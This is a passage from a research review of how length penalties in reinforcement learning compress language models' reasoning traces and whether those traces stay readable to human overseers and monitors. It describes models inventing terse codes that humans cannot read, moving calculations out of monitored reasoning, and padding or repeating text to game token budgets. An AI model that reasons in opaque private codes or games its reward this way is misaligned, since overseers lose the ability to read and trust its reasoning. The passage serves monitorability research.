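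Xu and colleagues proposed their measure for machine learning in general, before reasoning models existed, but it fits reasoning text well. Suppose a network is given a multiple-choice question with four options and can only guess unless it writes. Its uncertainty before writing is 2 bits. If the trace leads it to the right option with certainty, the uncertainty falls to zero, so the trace has supplied 2 bits of usable information, although it has supplied none by Shannon's measure.

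The same trace can contain different amounts of usable information for different readers. If a person can't understand it and is as unsure of the answer after reading it as before, its usable information for that person is zero. Checking the answer protects only the trace's usefulness to the model. Xu and colleagues also prove that a reader whose methods are a subset of another's never predicts better than that other reader. This result doesn't help compare people with models, since each can do things that the other can't, so a trace may be very useful to the model and useless to its overseer, or the reverse.

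### Length budgets as an information bottleneck

Massoli and colleagues, at Qualcomm AI Research, treat shortened reasoning as a problem of lossy compression. They start from the information bottleneck, an older theory of how to squeeze an input into a smaller representation that keeps whatever helps to predict a target. The standard version assumes that the predictor sees only the representation. A transformer can look back at the question while it answers, so they treat the question as side information and look for traces that maximise

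I(Z; Y | X) − β × I(X; Z)

The first term favours traces that add information about the answer. The second penalises the information a trace holds about the question, and β sets the relative weight of the two terms.

Neither term is practical to compute directly. Massoli and colleagues replace the first with c, the usual check of the final answer, and the second with the cost of the trace under a fixed probability distribution Q, called the prior:

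r = c + β × Σ log Q(token | earlier tokens)

Each logarithm is negative, so each token reduces the reward, and the choice of Q determines by how much. If Q treats all tokens as equally likely, every token reduces the reward by log V regardless of its meaning, and the formula becomes the fixed length penalty. Massoli and colleagues also show that L1's Exact reward corresponds to a prior centred on the target length. Their own method uses an ordinary language model with frozen weights as Q, so each token reduces the reward by its surprisal, the logarithm of one over the probability that the model gives it.

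Penalizing tokens by their surprisal under the frozen model weakens the incentive to use private symbols. Suppose the model assigns the seven tokens of "let me check whether this is right" a total surprisal of 8 nats, and gives a rare symbol a probability of 1 in 100,000, or 11.5 nats. Under a flat penalty of log V, or 12.2 nats per token, the phrase incurs about 85 nats and the symbol 12.2, so switching to the symbol saves about 73 nats. Under the surprisal penalty, the symbol incurs 3.5 nats more than the phrase it replaces. The surprisal penalty is the length of the trace in the code of a reader who expects ordinary text, so it also penalizes the writer for diverging from what that reader expects.

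One weakness in Massoli and colleagues' derivation is that it assumes each question has exactly one correct answer, which makes I(Z; Y | X) zero for every trace. The objective works in practice because the answer check instead measures whether this particular network gets the answer right after writing this trace. That is close to what Xu and colleagues call usable information.

They expect the surprisal penalty to suppress redundant text, even though it is smallest for predictable filler and among the largest for a surprising step that solves the problem. They acknowledge that the penalty may fall on essential steps and rely on the answer check to preserve them. Their results suggest that the check does preserve them, since models trained with the surprisal penalty were 1.6 to 3.9 percentage points more accurate than models trained with the flat penalty at roughly equal average length.

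The wording in these experiments looks ordinary. Compared with the most accurate version trained with a flat per-token penalty, the surprisal-based penalty cut phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me check" from 12.2 to 7.5 per 1,000 tokens in one small model, and from 10.6 to 5.3 in another. The dips to 0.1 nats per token disappeared, and the minimum rose to about 0.2. In one printed example, the model must add up the digits of the two-digit number whose cube is 912,673. The original model took 965 tokens of trial and error, and the trained one took 210 tokens of plain sentences. Massoli and colleagues print only three such pairs, too few to show how often this happens. The phrase counts are better evidence about the flat penalty, because a model that still writes phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" a dozen times per 1,000 tokens hasn't abandoned conversational English. But the standard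 training run lasted only 150 steps, which leaves little time for a new code to develop.

This objective does not include a human reader. The frozen model comes closest, since it was trained on text that people wrote and penalizes odd wording. But it scores only how expected the words are, so fluent prose that leaves out a step a person needs would incur no extra penalty. Usable information can account for a reader, but someone has to choose a person or a monitor as that reader.

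*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) adds a monitor to the theory and gives a lower bound on the information it needs to reach a desired accuracy. Fano's inequality, a standard result, shows roughly how much information that is. If a model is as likely as not to have copied its answer, a monitor needs at least 0.71 bits to judge whether it did with 95 per cent accuracy. A single token can carry many times that much, so shortness alone does not prevent this kind of monitoring. The trace must still contain the relevant information in a form the monitor can decode, and a length reward does not ensure either condition.

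### Why training may stop short of the shortest code

The theory describes the best possible code, which training may never find, partly because a private symbol may appear too rarely for any reward to reinforce it. If a model uses a certain symbol to mean "let me check" in one answer out of ten million, a training run of 300,000 answers will most likely contain no case to reward. Models drop "the" or write an arrow for "therefore" often enough for training to reinforce these habits. The easiest way to shorten the wording is therefore to use clipped English and familiar notation, and training may go no further.

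Many developers also subtract a penalty for departing from the original model, which discourages changes in wording. The penalty is a coefficient times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and the original. Massoli and colleagues list a coefficient of 0.0005 but didn't test its effect on wording. Suppose the length penalty is also 0.0005 per token. If the trained model always writes a symbol where the original would have written it one time in a million, the divergence rises by ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats, which increases the penalty by about 0.007. The six tokens the symbol saves reduce the length penalty by only 0.003, so it would have to save at least 14 to increase the total reward.

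By the same arithmetic, cutting repetition incurs a much smaller penalty. If the original model stopped after its first correct answer one time in ten, always stopping there adds 2.3 nats, for a penalty of about 0.001. If that saves 500 tokens, the gain is 0.25. Real algorithms average and rescale these quantities, so the figures are rough, but the two cases differ by a factor of several hundred. Where developers set the coefficient to zero, the trained model can change its wording without this penalty.

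A model also has to be able to interpret a private code as soon as it invents one. If it writes a new symbol in place of a phrase and can't interpret that symbol correctly a few lines later, its answer is more likely to be wrong, and training makes the symbol rarer. Algebra, programming languages and foreign languages avoid this difficulty because the model learned to read them before reinforcement learning began. People can also read them, or find someone who can.

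### Codes that artificial agents have invented

Well before reasoning models existed, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) studied how networks invent codes. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, they trained two small networks from scratch, a speaker and a listener. The speaker received one of 1,000 inputs and sent a message from which the listener had to identify the input. Some inputs were far more common than others, as words are in human languages, and the most common came up 13 per cent of the time. An efficient code would give that input the shortest message.

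The networks did the opposite, giving the most common inputs the longest messages. They had 40 symbols to choose from and could use up to 30 per message. Their messages averaged 29.40 symbols, while the best possible code averages 2.29. Chaabouni and colleagues traced the long messages to the listener, since even untrained listeners told long messages apart more easily, and nothing penalized the speaker for length.

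Adding a length penalty reduced the average message to 7.22 symbols and gave common inputs shorter messages, but the code was still about three times as long as the best possible one. Fewer training runs succeeded with the penalty, and fewer still as it grew. In a version with 1,000 symbols, one penalty setting brought the messages close to the optimum, and anything stronger kept the networks from developing a working code. This supports the claim that efficient codes appear only when length is penalized. It also shows how hard it is for two networks to agree on a code when every symbol is penalized. However, these networks started without any language, so they had no English to fall back on.

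Later work uses language models, which already know English. In *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), two agents had to rescue a fictional alien called the Veyru. One agent saw the symptoms and the other had the list of treatments, which changed every round so that the agents couldn't memorise it. Each character they sent took a second, and they had 2,000 seconds per round under low pressure and 150 under high pressure. In half of the settings, the agents could also agree on conventions between rounds in a "postmortem" channel, without using any of this time. The main experiment used GPT 5.4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, with ten runs of 15 rounds in each setting.

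The agents kept to English when they had plenty of time. Under high pressure and with the postmortem channel, they developed terse codes that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues describe as incomprehensible to humans. The researchers measured the messages' perplexity under GPT-2, an older language model trained on English, and found that it rose from about 320 to 1,700. The base-2 logarithm of perplexity is the average number of bits per token needed to encode the messages using GPT-2's predictions, so that average rose from roughly 8.3 to 10.7. The increase shows that the messages became less like English, but it doesn't measure how long a person would need to learn the code.

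The agents needed the postmortem channel to develop a new language, so penalizing length was not enough on its own. Two weaker models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, failed to invent a code even with the channel. But they could learn an existing code from the messages and actions of earlier rounds, without seeing the discussions in which the agents had defined it. An overseer with enough examples of a code in use might be able to learn it the same way.

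Two differences limit how far this carries over to length penalties. These agents changed their language by talking and remembering earlier rounds, without reinforcement learning, whereas a model in training has no unpenalized channel for discussing its notation. They were also penalized per character, which rewards abbreviations that would save few tokens or none. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues chose characters partly because the models were poor at estimating their own token use.

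Pei, Huang and Wang (2026), in *When LLMs Develop Languages*, showed a language model a few dozen solved problems and asked it to invent a compact symbolic language for reasoning. The model then solved further problems in several such languages. They selected the answers that were correct and short, and had the model use them to revise the languages over several generations. The model's weights never changed. Across a range of reasoning benchmarks, the method generated three to six times fewer tokens than ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, at about the same accuracy. Some of that reduction presumably came from dropping repetition.

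This is the clearest sign that capable models can reason in a denser notation when asked to design one. The search for a code took place outside the reasoning itself, much like the postmortem discussions. Each language came with a written card listing its symbols and rules, which the model had to read along with the question, adding input tokens. Anyone with the prompt can read the card too. If reinforcement learning ever produced such a code, the codebook would be in the network's weights, where it would take up no tokens and an overseer couldn't look it up.

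## Token-saving experiments: how far reasoning can shrink and what drops out

Models will write shorthand when prompted to, without any reward or invented language. Prompting experiments show how short reasoning can get while the answers stay mostly right. In experiments with length rewards, models learn through training how to save tokens, and they don't make the same cuts a person would.

### Shorthand on request

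In *Chain of Draft*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to think step by step but keep only a minimum draft of each step, "with 5 words at most". The prompt included a few worked examples in this style. For a problem that asks how many lollipops Jason gave away if he had 20 and now has 12, the draft reads "20 - x = 12; x = 20 - 12 = 8". Like the shorthand for the pens problem, it keeps the arithmetic but leaves out the names of things.

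On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the drafts cut GPT-4o's answers from about 205 tokens to 44, and its accuracy fell from 95.4 to 91.1 per cent. Claude's answers went from 190 tokens to 40, and its accuracy from 95.8 to 91.4 per cent. Without the worked examples, the method did much worse. Xu, Xie and colleagues suspect that such terse notes are rare in models' training data. If so, reinforcement learning would also have few of them to reward.

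Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, compared about thirty prompts that asked for shorter reasoning. Some limited the number of words or steps, and others required abbreviations, numbers only, no punctuation, or Chinese. The traces looked very different, but for a given model and set of problems they fell close to a single curve of accuracy against length.

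The paper explains the curve by giving each question a threshold, its token complexity, the smallest number of tokens with which the model gets the answer right. A trace at least that long succeeds and a shorter one fails, almost regardless of how the model words it. Suppose three questions have thresholds of 20, 60 and 200 tokens. A prompt that always produces 60 tokens solves the first two and uses 180 tokens across all three. If the thresholds were known in advance, the model could solve the same two with 80 tokens and skip the third. Real prompts fell far short of this ideal, and Lee, Che and Peng recommend giving easier questions shorter answers to get closer to it.

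This result is evidence against using shorthand to save tokens. If accuracy depends on the number of tokens and hardly on their style, an abbreviated trace is no more accurate than plain, brief prose of the same length. That fits the argument that every token, whatever it is, gives the network one more pass. However, prompting can only bring out habits the model already has.

### Shorthand taught by example

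*TokenSkip* (Xia, Leong and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a model on shortened versions of its own worked solutions. The researchers used a second model to score each token's importance, then deleted the least important tokens before training. In the paper's example about people's ages, the shortened text includes "Marcus five years younger 26 - 5 = 21". On GSM8K, the open model Qwen2.5-14B went from 313 tokens to 181 and lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy.

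A smaller model may lose more accuracy for the same saving. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) list TokenSkip results for Qwen2.5-7B in *Selective Latent Thinking*, but do not say who ran the tests. The model's answers shrank from 309 tokens to 172, and its accuracy fell from 91.3 to 83.8 per cent. On GSM-Hard, which has similar problems with larger numbers, accuracy fell from 54.7 to 46.9 per cent.

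The same paper contains a better demonstration of shorthand, although Xie and colleagues don't present it as one. They trained one version of a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on school problems with solutions written in sentences, and another on solutions written as bare equations, such as 5 × 2 = 10 followed by 30 / 10 = 3. Over four test sets, the sentence version averaged 62 tokens and 56.9 per cent accuracy, while the equation version averaged 21 tokens, about a third as many, and 57.0 per cent accuracy.

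Token complexity therefore depends on both the question and what the model has been trained on. Prompting GPT-4o to use abbreviations may bring no benefit beyond that of a shorter response, but training on thousands of examples in a compact notation can reduce the number of tokens a model needs. The notation here is school arithmetic, which anyone can follow with the question alongside.

These experiments show that models can reason in shorthand, but not that a length reward would lead them to do it. In each experiment, a person chose the style by writing the examples, setting the pruning rule or supplying the equations. With a length reward, the style depends on training, and the model can also learn to save tokens by dropping steps.

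### A fixed penalty that made accuracy collapse

Xie and colleagues also trained the sentence-writing Llama model with a fixed penalty of 0.005 per token, as a baseline for their own method. After 50 training steps, its GSM8K answers had shrunk from 78.4 to 29.4 tokens, and its accuracy had fallen from 53.9 to 35.6 per cent.

The table compares this run with two other versions of the same model from the paper. The last column shows test accuracy minus the penalty of 0.005 per token.

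| Model on GSM8K | Tokens | Accuracy, per cent | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on sentences, before the penalty | 78.4 | 53.9 | 0.15 |
| After 30 steps with the penalty | 48.2 | 41.6 | 0.18 |
| After 50 steps with the penalty | 29.4 | 35.6 | 0.21 |
| Trained on equations | 25.2 | 52.8 | 0.40 |
| Trained to answer without reasoning | 0 | 21.2 | 0.21 |

The average reward rose throughout, even as the model got worse at the problems, because the gain from shorter responses outweighed the loss in accuracy. With this penalty, cutting a token raises the reward as long as it lowers accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A model that did no reasoning would have received about the same reward as the one after 50 steps, or slightly less if the few tokens of the answer are counted.

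The equation-writing model would have received nearly twice as much reward. So a good shorthand existed for these problems, this network could learn it, and it would have scored higher on the reward than anything else in the table. The training run didn't produce that shorthand. It shortened the reasoning to a similar length but lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points.

Two features of the run make this less surprising. It lasted only fifty steps, whereas the equation-writing model learned from a large set of worked examples. Xie and colleagues also penalised departures from the original model, with a coefficient of 0.04, 80 times the one in Massoli and colleagues' experiments. If the original model would write a bare equation in place of a sentence one time in a thousand, always doing so adds 6.9 nats of divergence, for a penalty of about 0.28, while saving 15 tokens gains only 0.075. A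 longer run with a weaker penalty might have found the equations.

On easy problems, the collapse also shortened answers past the point where it raised the reward. On MultiArith, a simpler set, answers fell from 41.3 to 17.7 tokens and accuracy from 97.8 to 83.9 per cent, which lowers the average reward slightly, from 0.77 to 0.75. The model had presumably learned a general habit of stopping early because it raised the reward across the training problems as a whole.

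### When a long correct answer earns nothing

*ExpThink* (Bian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases its reward on the shortest correct answer the model has given so far to each training problem. A correct answer within 10 per cent of that length gets a reward of 1, a longer correct answer gets a smaller reward called r_pen, and a wrong answer gets 0.

The four answers from the earlier example show how r_pen affects training. A, B and D are correct, with 400, 900 and 1,600 tokens, and C is wrong. If A's 400 tokens are the record, only correct answers of up to 440 tokens earn the full reward. With r_pen at 0, B and D score the same as C, so training discourages all three equally, even though B and D are correct. With r_pen at 0.5, B and D score the group's average, so training neither reinforces nor discourages them, while it reinforces A and discourages C. At 0.7, B and D score slightly above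 average, so training mildly reinforces them too.

The main experiments on r_pen used a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. With r_pen at 0, the model's answers during training shrank from about 7,600 tokens to under 500 within 100 steps, and its accuracy on AMC23, a set of school competition problems, fell from about 55 per cent to below 35. With r_pen at 0.5, its answers shrank gradually from about 7,300 tokens to 2,600 over 364 steps, and its accuracy on AMC23 rose above 65 per cent.

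The next table shows results on two other test sets, MATH-500 (500 competition problems) and AIME24 (30 much harder problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination).

| Setting | MATH-500: tokens | MATH-500: accuracy, per cent | AIME24: tokens | AIME24: accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4,636 | 81.0 | 12,019 | 27.9 |
| r_pen = 0 | 314 | 43.6 | 1,510 | 7.9 |
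| r_pen = 0.3 | 651 | 70.4 | 2,781 | 16.9 |
| r_pen = 0.5 | 1,417 | 82.2 | 5,350 | 28.8 |
| r_pen = 0.7 | 2,343 | 84.8 | 7,557 | 35.8 |

Bian and colleagues resumed the runs with r_pen at 0.3 and 0.7 from versions saved partway through training, so the comparison between 0 and 0.5 is the most reliable. Long correct answers lose all their reward only when r_pen is 0. Bian and colleagues attribute the collapse to the lack of a penalty for short wrong answers, but wrong answers earn 0 at every setting.

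The record probably makes this worse, because it can only get shorter. If the model once guesses an answer correctly in 200 tokens, no later solution to that problem longer than 220 tokens gets the full reward. A sound 1,500-token solution still scores higher than a wrong answer when r_pen is 0.5, but it gets nothing when r_pen is 0, because the model is then rewarded only for correct answers within 10% of its shortest one.

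The rise in accuracy at 0.5 is weaker evidence that shorter reasoning is better. Bian and colleagues capped test answers at 16,384 tokens, and the original model often hit that limit on hard problems. When they sorted the MATH-500 problems into fifths by the length of the original model's answers, accuracy rose from 41 to 52 per cent on the fifth with the longest answers but fell from 87 to 80 per cent on the next fifth. Each fifth has only 100 problems, so chance may account for some of this. Still, the pattern suggests that the model gained by finishing within the limit and may have lost some accuracy on problems where it already had enough room. Bian and colleagues also left a matched comparison with the training method they built on for later work, so part of the gain may come from extra training in mathematics.

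### From removing redundancy to removing reasoning

A single penalty can produce one kind of shortening and then the other. In *Implicit Compression Regularization*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where the switch happens. For each problem, they had the model write eight answers and computed the correlation between an answer's length and whether it was correct. They then averaged these correlations over the problems in a batch.

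A negative correlation means that the shorter answers to a problem tend to be the correct ones. Answers A to D have a positive correlation, because the only wrong answer, C, is the shortest. If C had been 3,000 tokens long and still wrong, the correlation would be negative.

Wang and colleagues trained with two kinds of length penalty, one with fixed thresholds and one taken from Kimi Team, each at three strengths. In every case the correlation started negative and moved towards zero as training went on. Stronger penalties shortened the answers faster, but the model lost more accuracy for the same reduction in length.

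Wang and colleagues interpret this as a change in what the penalty removes. At first the model writes too much, and its shorter answers tend to be the correct ones, so favouring them does little harm. As the redundancy disappears, shorter answers are no longer more likely to be correct, but the penalty still favours them and starts to remove reasoning that the model needs. They call a negative correlation between length and correctness "overthinking" and a positive one "underthinking".

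The correlation alone can't establish this. Training capped answers at 8,192 tokens, and one of the models, Qwen3-4B, averaged more than 12,000 tokens on AIME24 before training. Many early answers to hard problems must therefore have been very long, and wrong simply because the limit cut them off. As answers got shorter, fewer would have hit the limit, and the correlation would have moved towards zero even if the model had lost no useful reasoning. Accuracy also began to fall while the correlation was still negative, so the paper's boundary at zero doesn't mark where the damage starts. Wang and colleagues describe the measure as coarse, since one average can hide that a model reasons too much on some problems and too little on others.

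The test results support their reading better. Kimi Team's penalty shortened Qwen3-4B's answers on GSM8K from 1,602 tokens to 437, while accuracy fell only from 94.8 to 93.3 per cent. On AIME24 the answers shrank by a smaller share, from 12,354 tokens to 4,444, but accuracy fell from 61.9 to 43.8 per cent. The model could do without most of its text on the easy problems, but it needed much of what it removed on the hard ones.

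Lewis-Lim and colleagues' models kept their accuracy under the same kind of reward, perhaps because the researchers selected the best-scoring version of each. The starting model matters too. With Kimi Team's penalty, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1 improved from 55.6 to 60.6 per cent over seven test sets, while its answers shrank by a quarter. Training with the ordinary correctness reward raised its accuracy by the same amount but hardly shortened its answers, so the penalty barely affected this model's accuracy gain.

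Wang and colleagues' own method gives an extra reward to the shortest correct answer in each group and otherwise rewards only correctness. On Qwen3-4B, it ended at an average of 4,716 tokens and scored 71.3 per cent, while the penalty with fixed thresholds ended at 4,712 tokens and scored 66.3 per cent. Two models can therefore have the same compression ratio even though one has kept more of the reasoning it needs.

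### Compression against exploration

A penalty can also stop shortening the reasoning before all the redundancy is gone. In *Entropy-Guided Reasoning Compression*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2025) attribute this to a conflict over entropy, meaning the model's uncertainty about what to write next. Training for short answers lowers entropy by concentrating the model on a few concise lines of reasoning, while training for correct answers raises it by encouraging the model to try different ones, which tends to lengthen the text.

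They find the conflict in particular words. Many of the tokens the model is most uncertain about are words such as "Then", "Therefore", "Similarly" and "Alternatively", which often open a new step. Training changes the scores of uncertain tokens most. If the model already gives a token a probability of 99 per cent, the update to its score is proportional to 1 − 0.99, or 0.01, but at 30 per cent it is proportional to 0.7. When a long answer is correct, training therefore makes these words more likely, and the model starts more new steps. The compression objective then penalises the same words as redundant.

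Zhu and colleagues trained a small model on two objectives at once, compression and accuracy. They used the compression objective for problems the model solved at least half the time and the accuracy objective for the rest. The number of problems that qualified for compression rose for about 200 steps, then levelled off. The answers nearly stopped getting shorter after about 400 steps, and another 400 steps made little difference.

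Training for brevity and accuracy in separate stages worked better. The model first spent 400 steps on compression, using only correct answers and favouring short ones, then 400 steps on accuracy with more random sampling. On competition mathematics, a 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 5,485 tokens to 1,180, with accuracy almost unchanged at 87.4 per cent. With the stages reversed, it reached a similar length, but accuracy was only 83.6 per cent. The 7-billion-parameter model also gave far shorter answers, but it lost accuracy on four of the six test sets, so the paper's claim that accuracy "consistently improves" is too strong.

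Their theoretical argument that compression must lower entropy is also weaker than they suggest. It relies on extra information lowering uncertainty on average, but a particular piece of information can leave a model more uncertain than before. The stalled training run is better evidence for the conflict. It suggests that a model trained on both objectives can settle at a length where some padding remains, long before it needs to compress its wording.

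### Sorting what vanished

Much of what ExpThink removed was repetition and hesitation. Bian and colleagues counted nine words and phrases that often signal doubt or a change of direction, such as "But", "Wait" and "Hmm". Their combined count fell by 79 per cent, and the count for "Wait" fell by 86 per cent. The number of text blocks separated by blank lines fell from 218 to 81 per answer.

After training, the model seems to have written fewer blocks of about the same size rather than switching to shorthand, which should have made each block noticeably shorter. Dividing the average answer lengths on the five mathematics test sets by the number of blocks gives about 37 tokens per block before training and 36 after. This calculation is rough, because the block counts may cover a different mix of problems.

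Some checks catch mistakes, so counting "Wait" can't show that every deleted passage was unnecessary. But accuracy held steady at r_pen = 0.5, which suggests that most of the deleted checks weren't catching mistakes, at least on problems like those tested.

Dropped steps most likely explain the large accuracy losses in the Llama model under the fixed penalty, ExpThink with r_pen at 0, and Qwen3-4B on AIME24. A model that had only tightened its wording should have kept its score. However, a model that switched to a shorthand it couldn't reliably interpret would also lose accuracy. Only the reasoning text could distinguish the two explanations, and nobody has published any for the Llama and Qwen runs.

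Where accuracy holds, the model may still be carrying out the missing steps without writing them down. None of the experiments with length rewards tested for this, but Xie and colleagues built a system designed to leave some reasoning unwritten. A small added network predicts the next few tokens of reasoning. If its confidence is high enough, the system compresses up to five tokens into one vector, a list of numbers that the main model takes as input in place of the text. In the printed examples, the system compresses connecting words such as "She needs" and writes out the intermediate results. On Llama-3.2-1B, it cut the written tokens by 58 per cent and lowered accuracy by 2.8 points.

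Another experiment tested which tokens the model could spare by folding text according to fixed rules. Qwen3-4B's score on GSM-Hard fell from 54.7 to 17.3 per cent when random stretches were folded, but only to 51.8 per cent when every number was left in place. The first rule also kept much less text, about 30 per cent of the original length on these problems, compared with about 80 per cent for the second. The result still suggests that a network can do without much of a solution's grammar more easily than without its numbers. Losing the connecting words hurts readers more than the network, because readers need those words to know what each number refers to.

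Zhu and colleagues describe a change that doesn't fit any of the four ways of shortening reasoning. On an AIME24 problem, the original model worked through the algebra in its reasoning and again in the final answer. The compressed model wrote only an outline in its reasoning and did the calculations in the answer. This is ordinary cutting of repetition, and a user who reads the answer still sees the steps. But an automated monitor that reads only the reasoning would get only the outline, without the calculations. The paper presents this as a general pattern in the compressed model but doesn't report how often it happens.

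There is little direct evidence about shorthand because hardly anyone looked for it. Xie and colleagues print no text from the run with the fixed penalty and don't report any measure of its wording. Wang and colleagues report only length, accuracy and the correlation between them. Zhu and colleagues list the words that were most uncertain during training, but they don't count how often "Therefore" appears before and after compression, so a reader can't tell whether the model dropped the connecting words, the steps they introduced, or both.

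Bian and colleagues print eight pairs of traces, and the compressed ones are in readable English with some clipped phrases, such as "Build a frequency dict." But the printed traces are far too short for the token counts beside them. The paper lists one at 1,416 tokens, but it is a short paragraph with no sign that anything is missing. The traces may have been edited, so they are poor evidence about wording.

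Readable wording doesn't guarantee sound steps. In one of these problems, the task is to count the intervals on which a polynomial is positive, and the answer is six. The compressed trace lists six intervals, but three are wrong. The original model's longer trace also lists six, and two are wrong. If the printed lists match what the models wrote, both answers would have earned the reward for correctness, because the program checks only the final number.

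## Training experiments that looked for unreadable wording

Only a few researchers have trained models under pressure to shorten their reasoning and then checked whether people could still read it. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* reports a project from the autumn 2025 round of SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research. The team wanted to give others a model to study whose reasoning was compressed and unreadable but still led to correct answers. They tried to produce one with token budgets and did not succeed.

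### Models, reward and judge

The SPAR team started from two open models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, and used the larger, 7-billion-parameter model for the length experiments. The training problems came from Big-Math, a collection that ranges from GSM8K's school problems to olympiad questions. The team trained with GRPO, typically using 128 problems per step and five answers per problem. To save computing power, they froze the model's original weights and trained only small low-rank matrices added to them.

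The team based its reward on L1's Exact reward, which subtracts α for each token an answer is over or under its budget. It usually set α to 0.002, almost seven times L1's value. Missing the budget by 100 tokens therefore lowered the reward as much as a drop of 20 percentage points in accuracy would, compared with 3 points in L1.

The team had another model, Grok 4 Fast, rate reasoning text from 0 (strangest) to 100 (most readable). The prompt asked it to consider whether the text was in English, its grammar, its choice of words, how easy it was to understand, and whether it was too terse or too wordy. A single score for all of this is hard to interpret, because clear text loses points for being in Chinese or in terse shorthand. The prompt also left out the maths problem, which readers often need in order to follow shorthand. The team reports a readability comparison only for the temperature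 experiments described below, so their conclusion about token budgets rests on reading the traces rather than on these scores.

### What the token budgets produced

The first run mixed budgets of 10 and 500 tokens and covered 8,000 training examples. By the end, answers to the 10-token problems took about 270 tokens and were right 86.5 per cent of the time, against 88.8 per cent for the 500-token problems. The model had learned to tell the two budgets apart, but it still had reason to shorten its answers. A correct answer of 270 tokens received a reward of 1 − 0.002 × 260 = 0.48, so cutting it to 10 tokens would have roughly doubled the reward. On the 500-token problems, the model sometimes padded its answers. In one trace it multiplied 3 by 5, then made up a "Problem 2" from the instructions about the token budget and tried to answer that too.

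A longer run used about 30,000 examples and gave every problem a budget of 50 tokens. By the end, the model had mostly stopped calculating and was adjusting its text to reach exactly 50 tokens. In one problem, A finishes a 200-metre race in 18 seconds, 7 seconds ahead of B, and the model had to find how many metres A wins by. It stated that the speeds and the time difference were known, then wrote, "The result is 14 meters. The answer is 14. The result is 14 meters."

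The right answer is 56 metres. B takes 25 seconds, so B runs 8 metres per second and has 7 seconds left to run when A finishes. That explanation takes about 30 tokens in ordinary English. It would have fit within the budget without shorthand, but the model filled the budget with repetition.

The team blames the reward because it penalises even small misses. They found that the training reward itself could fall in long runs, which a simple trade of accuracy for length wouldn't explain. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies the length term in groups where every answer is wrong. If the team kept that step, it may be part of the reason.

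They next tried a reward with a window of w tokens around the budget T, inside which the model pays nothing:

r = c − α × max(0, |T − n| − w)

They set w to 50 and gradually lowered the budgets over 30,000 problems. They drew each budget from a range of 300 to 500 tokens in the first quarter of training, and 0 to 200 in the last 15 per cent. By the end, the model used about 180 tokens on average, largely regardless of the exact budget, and its accuracy had fallen from a peak of 80 per cent to 47 per cent.

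The team describes the reasoning from this run as generally legible, though not always coherent. The model tended to write a plan in its reasoning and do the calculations in its answer, as Zhu and colleagues' compressed model did. On one problem about the root of an equation, the reasoning is three sentences about which signs to check, and the model does all the checking in its answer. Increasing the penalty gradually instead of applying it in full from the start slowed learning but led to much the same result.

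None of these runs produced a working shorthand. The model shortened its reasoning by guessing or by moving work into the answer, and it added filler when it had tokens to spare.

### Strange tokens from a high temperature

The same project produced very strange text when it changed the sampling temperature instead of the length reward. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature 1, the program picks tokens with the probabilities the model gives them. At temperature 1.5, it raises each probability to the power 1/1.5 and rescales the results to add up to 1, which makes unlikely tokens more likely to be picked.

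The effect can be large because a vocabulary contains so many unlikely tokens. Suppose one sensible token has a probability of 99.9 per cent and 100,000 others share the remaining 0.1 per cent equally. At temperature 1.5, the others' combined probability rises to about 32 per cent. Real models spread the remaining probability less evenly, but the example shows how the sampler can insert tokens to which the model assigns almost no probability.

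On GSM8K, the SPAR team trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model at temperature 1.5 with a small reward for uncertainty, called an entropy bonus. In several runs, the model wrote more and more odd tokens while its accuracy held steady or rose. Without the bonus, or at temperature 1.3, it wrote little or no odd text. In a longer run on about 64,000 Big-Math problems, odd tokens appeared even without the bonus. Some remained when the team sampled the trained model at temperature 1, so the model itself had become more likely to write them.

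GRPO reinforces every token of a correct answer, including any fragments the sampler inserted, so the model learns to reach correct answers despite the fragments and also learns to produce some of them itself.

The traces suggest that the odd tokens played no part in the reasoning. In one problem, a woman needs an 800-dollar phone, can trade in her old one for 240 dollars and earns 80 dollars a week. The trace contains many programming terms and characters from several scripts, but in the readable sentences between them the model subtracts 240 from 800 and divides 560 by 80. In another trace, the model writes "FFFFFF need to find the total number of walnut trees after planting", with "FFFFFF" roughly where "I" would go. The odd tokens mostly replaced filler like this, while the steps needed for the answer stayed readable.

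When the team asked the model what its odd tokens meant, it couldn't refer to the right ones, let alone explain them. This is weaker evidence, because a model could use a token without being able to describe how. The team didn't test whether accuracy fell without the odd tokens. They note that deleting the tokens from a trace would leave the model with text unlike anything it had seen in training, which could cause errors even if the tokens meant nothing. They also acknowledge that a longer training run might teach a model to use tokens it first learned to ignore.

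They also reversed the usual penalty for diverging from the original model, rewarding divergence instead. The model often solved the problem in ordinary sentences and then added hundreds of tokens of repeated punctuation. At a temperature of 0.3, the output often stayed readable throughout. Adding junk at the end earns the reward without risking a wrong answer, whereas reasoning in a new notation could lead to mistakes.

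In a comment under the SPAR write-up, williawa describes odd text that appeared under a length reward meant to make reasoning longer. Williawa was training Qwen3-4B to forecast prediction markets, and its reasoning shrank because the task was too hard. A penalty for being more than 200 tokens above or below 1,000 stopped the shrinking, but the text drifted into sentences that sounded like analysis and meant very little. A target of 600 tokens with a margin of 400 gave normal text, while a target of about 1,600, the average length before training, gave complete nonsense. This evidence is anecdotal, since williawa had deleted the logs and could show only one trace. It is consistent with the padding in the SPAR runs, as a model that must reach a set length but has nothing useful to add may pad its reasoning with any text at all.

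### How the unit of length changes the wording

In *Reasoning Under Pressure*, MacDermott and colleagues (2025) penalised the number of words and found no consistent effect on monitorability. However, their models began reasoning in Chinese, which may have happened because the penalty counted words.

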